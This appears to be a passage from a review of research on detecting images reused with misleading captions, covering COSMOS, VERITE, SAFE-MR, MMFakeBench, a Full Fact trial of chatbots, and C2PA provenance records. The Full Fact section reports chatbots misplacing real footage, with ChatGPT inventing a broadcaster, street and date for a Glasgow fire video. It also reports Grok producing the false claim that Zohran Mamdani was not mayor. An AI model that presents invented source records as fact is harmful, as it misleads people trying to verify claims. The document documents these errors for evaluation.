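Researchers still develop detectors that use only the image and caption. *UNMATCH* (2026) compares small parts of the image with parts of the caption. This could help when a caption mentions a crowd and the photograph shows two people. It can't help with the flood example, where no part of the image conflicts with the caption.

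### Comparing two captions for one image

When someone reuses a photograph, its original caption often still exists elsewhere. *COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) presents a detector that takes an image and two captions and checks whether the captions conflict.

Two captions can differ without conflicting. If a photograph shows a rescue boat in a flooded street, one caption may describe the crew and the other a shopkeeper watching from a doorway. COSMOS therefore first works out which part of the image each caption describes. An object detector draws up to ten boxes, and a trained network turns each box and the caption into vectors. The score for a caption is its best match:

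S = maxᵢ (bᵢ · c)

where bᵢ is the vector for box *i* and c the vector for the caption. The network learned this from about 160,000 news photographs, by scoring each photograph's own caption above a random one. It needed no examples of misuse.

The detector then flags the image as out of context if two conditions hold:

- The best boxes for the two captions overlap by more than 0.5, measured as the area in both boxes divided by the area in either.
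- A language model rates the similarity of the two captions below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Aneja and colleagues tested the method on 1,700 images from news sites and the fact-checking site Snopes, half of them out of context. It was right 85 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for a language model that compared the captions without the image.

The rule would probably miss the conflict between the flood captions. "A flood in Mabi in 2018" and "a flood in City A in 2025" describe the same kind of event, so a general measure of similarity may well score them above 0.5. The system also replaces names in captions with general words, such as "location" for the town of Granby. If it does this before comparing the captions, it removes the detail that differs. When COSMOS does find a conflict, it doesn't determine which caption is false, or whether both are.

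### How VERITE removed a shortcut

A detector can do well on a benchmark without comparing the image and text. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in two widely used benchmarks by training the same type of model on images alone, text alone or both. In these tests, the model received one caption at a time, including on the COSMOS images.

| Benchmark | Image only | Text only | Best result with both |
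|---|---|---|---|
| VMU-Twitter | 83.7% | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| COSMOS | 64.5% | 72.6% | 66.9% |

On VMU-Twitter, a set of tweets with pictures, the model did best without the tweets' text. Many of the pictures were digitally altered, so the falsehood was in the image itself. The training set had only 410 images for more than 16,000 tweets, so the model could learn to classify them with little use of the text. On COSMOS, the model did best without the images. In a sample of 200 pairs, 41 per cent were false claims with a loosely related picture, such as a claim about dead people voting, and these could be detected from the wording alone.

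Papadopoulos and colleagues built VERITE to prevent this. They took 338 photographs, each with a true and a false caption, from articles by Snopes and Reuters. For most of the true captions, they also found a misleading photograph through Google. In one example, the true caption places a collapsed railway bridge near Murmansk in June 2020, and the false one dates it to 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine. The misleading photograph shows a collapsed bridge in Chile.

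The Murmansk photograph therefore appears once with its true caption and once with a false one, and the true caption also appears once with the wrong photograph. A model that uses only the photograph has to give the same answer for both captions, so it is wrong at least once. The researchers also removed words such as "allegedly" and gave the true and false captions a similar structure.

The design doesn't remove the shortcut completely, because the false captions and the misleading photographs each appear only once. A text-only model that recognised every false caption by its style could still get 67.6 per cent right on the three-way choice between a true pair, a wrong caption and a wrong photograph. But the best text-only model reached only 43.7 per cent and the best image-only model 37.5 per cent, compared with about a third for guessing. The best model using both text and images reached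 52.1 per cent.

VERITE also shows how much accuracy a detector can lose outside its training data. The table shows how well the same type of model, trained on four different datasets, separated true pairs from one kind of false pair. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right.

| Training data | Similar test data | VERITE, wrong photograph | VERITE, wrong caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, matched by caption | 84.3% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
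| News captions with names swapped | 91.2% | 67.2% | 58.6% |
| Reddit posts (Fakeddit) | 94.5% | 48.3% | 53.6% |
| News photographs with false Reddit captions | 94.3% | 52.0% | 58.4% |

The models that scored highest on familiar data were among the worst on VERITE. None did well at detecting wrong captions, the category closest to the flood example.

### Searching for the image's history

In 2022, Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz added web evidence to NewsCLIPpings. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) describes this evidence as including images found by searching for the caption and captions found by searching for the image. A detector can then compare the original caption with the retrieved captions and the original image with the retrieved images. The retrieved captions in effect provide the second caption that COSMOS needs.

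Newer systems give the search results to a VLM. *Multimodal Climate Disinformation Detection* (2026) combines GPT-4o with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of the image, and separate searches for the claim in the text. The reverse image search would help with the flood example, while a search for the claim might find only reports of other floods.

Ni designed SAFE-MR to recognise when the evidence isn't good enough. It works as follows:

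1. A small VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, splits the post into at most six claims.
2. The system searches for the claims and the image, and groups copies of the same report so that they don't count as independent confirmation.
3. A network estimates whether each piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is irrelevant, and gives more weight to reliable sources.
4. The system calculates the probability that the post is false and, separately, the probability *s* that the evidence is sufficient to decide. If *s* is too low or the verdict too uncertain, it abstains.

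To train the fourth step, Ni removed the decisive evidence from some examples and penalised the model if *s* didn't fall by at least 0.2:

loss = max(0, 0.2 − s(E) + s(E⁻))

where E is the full evidence and E⁻ what remains. If *s* is 0.9 with the 2018 source record and 0.8 without it, the loss is 0.1. If it falls to 0.3, the loss is 0.

SAFE-MR had a macro-F1 of 91.2 on NewsCLIPpings, 75.8 on VERITE and 85.2 on XFacta, a set of 2,400 recent real-world posts. A simpler detector given the same evidence scored 2.2 points lower on NewsCLIPpings and almost 5 points lower on each of the other two. Ni merged wrong captions and wrong photographs into one class on VERITE, so the 75.8 isn't comparable with the earlier 52.1 per cent.

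The 15-point drop from NewsCLIPpings to VERITE is the best indication here of how a recent detector performs on new sources, since its training data included no VERITE posts. Part of the drop may occur because evidence is easier to find for NewsCLIPpings. It consists of published news photographs, and a search can often find the original article, which is why Luo and colleagues told their participants not to use search engines.

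Abstaining also reduced mistakes. When SAFE-MR and a version that abstained according to its confidence both answered 80 per cent of cases, SAFE-MR was wrong on 8.5 per cent of those cases and the other version on 13.8 per cent. For 1,000 posts, that would mean 68 wrong verdicts instead of 110, with 200 left for people to check. But whether evidence is sufficient is a matter of judgement, and two human annotators agreed on it in only 82 per cent of the 600 training examples they checked.

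All these systems depend on the search finding something. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) tested this with videos, submitting 16 frames from each to Google Lens, a reverse image search. Google Lens found the original video 26 per cent of the time, compared with up to 60 per cent for repeated text searches. The rate for photographs may be higher, because search engines don't reliably index single frames from the middle of a video. New events are harder still, because the web may have no earlier copy of the image and no reliable report, in which case the system should abstain.

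### Tests that mix several kinds of falsehood

Someone checking a post doesn't know in advance whether the text is false, the image is fake or the two don't belong together. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers all three problems in one benchmark of 11,000 image-text pairs. In 30 per cent the text is false, in 10 per cent an edited or AI-generated image shows something untrue, and in 30 per cent the image and text don't match. The remaining 30 per cent are genuine. Many of the mismatched pairs come from NewsCLIPpings.

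With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4V scored a macro-F1 of 48.8 on the four-way choice. It scored 61.5 when prompted to check the text, the image and whether they matched, in that order, with help from Wikipedia. On a smaller validation set, this method scored 67.2 on false text but only 56.5 on mismatched pairs. Wikipedia often contains the facts needed to refute a false statement, but it seldom has a record of where a particular photograph came from.

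People chose the right category for 37.9 per cent of the pairs, while always answering "genuine" would have been right for 30 per cent. They had to identify the kind of falsehood as well as detect it, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that they believed a false caption.

A successor, OmniFake, has 98,592 pairs and adds combinations of altered images and altered text. *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of its AI-generated images passed for real in a check of 300. MIC-Bench, from *MIC* (2026), pairs each claim with a real news photograph and an edited version that contradicts the claim. As in VERITE, a model that reads only the claim can't tell the two apart, but a model that sees the images could succeed by detecting traces of editing and ignoring the claim.

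That second shortcut may be common. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, ran 3,375 experiments with simple classifiers on MMFakeBench and two other benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of their best method for combining image and text, and the average drop in accuracy across all methods when they removed either the image or the text.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Loss without the image | Loss without the text |
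|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 76.8% | 10.0 points | 5.3 points |
| MiRAGeNews | 88.8% | 26.6 points | 8.5 points |
| VLDBench | 65.1% | 14.2 points | 3.5 points |

Seven in ten pairs in MMFakeBench are false in some way, so a classifier that always answered "false" would score about 70 per cent. The classifiers were most accurate on MiRAGeNews, which consists of AI-generated news, and they also relied most on the image there. They may have learned to recognise generated images. If so, their accuracy on MiRAGeNews is weak evidence of how well they detect out-of-context pairs, in which every photograph is real.

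### Full Fact's trial of chatbots

Many people now check a suspicious post by asking a chatbot. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing how well this works. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They assessed the answers, then asked again after publication.

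In the first five months they found 39 major errors. Full Fact's account doesn't give the total number of answers, so we can't calculate an error rate, and the claims were ones that already needed checking. Several of the errors put real pictures or footage in the wrong place:

| What it really showed | What the chatbots answered |
|---|---|
| A fire near Glasgow Central Station | An Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv (Grok); a fire in Tel Aviv in October 2024 (ChatGPT) |
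| A gas explosion in Russia | A large fire in Belfast (Grok and two Gemini models) |
| A Corpus Christi procession in Poland | A protest in Southampton (Gemini 3.1 Pro); a protest by Polish farmers (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| A traffic jam in Armenia | People leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages (Grok); the Burning Man festival in Nevada (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

For the Glasgow fire, ChatGPT named an Israeli broadcaster, a street and the exact date the footage had supposedly first appeared. An invented source record like this is worse than a wrong guess because it looks like the one kind of evidence that could settle where the footage came from.

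The chatbots also misjudged whether pictures were genuine. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly identified real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave a correct answer. The models that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration also corrected their answers. Other corrections were incomplete. Grok and one Gemini model labelled an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as fake, citing the fact check, but two other Gemini models still described it as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then produced the false claim that he was not the mayor.

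OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their programming interfaces instead of the ordinary apps. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. A chatbot that couldn't open the link was in the same position as the models in the MIRAGE study, which described pictures they had never received. Google also pointed out that the Gemini models were out of date and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that test after Full Fact contacted it, when fact checks were probably already online, so the result doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before they were published.

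The corrections suggest that a chatbot can repeat a fact check after someone else has done it. This helps people who see the claim later, but it is less useful in the first hours of a news event. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* notes that earlier work had not established whether the verdicts and explanations of even dedicated detectors help real people who encounter these images.

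### What provenance records can establish

An image file can carry a provenance record, so nobody has to search for the image's history. The best-known standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Cameras and programs that support C2PA attach a record that may list the device, the time, any edits and whether an AI model generated the image. The record includes a digital signature, which identifies who vouches for it, and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the image afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

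If the flood picture had carried such a record with its date, a reader could have compared 2018 with the year in the caption, but the standard doesn't make that comparison itself. The caption usually appears in a post outside the signed file, so anyone can put a new caption beside an untouched photograph and the record remains valid. A publisher can include a caption in the record, but the signature then shows only who attached it, not whether it is true. Even a correct time and place can't confirm a claim about what caused the flood or how many people died.

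A missing record is not evidence of deception, because older photographs don't have one, many cameras don't create one, and a screenshot or an upload to a social network can remove it. A valid record can also mislead. A camera whose clock is wrong will sign the wrong date, and someone who photographs an old print can get a valid record for the new photograph.
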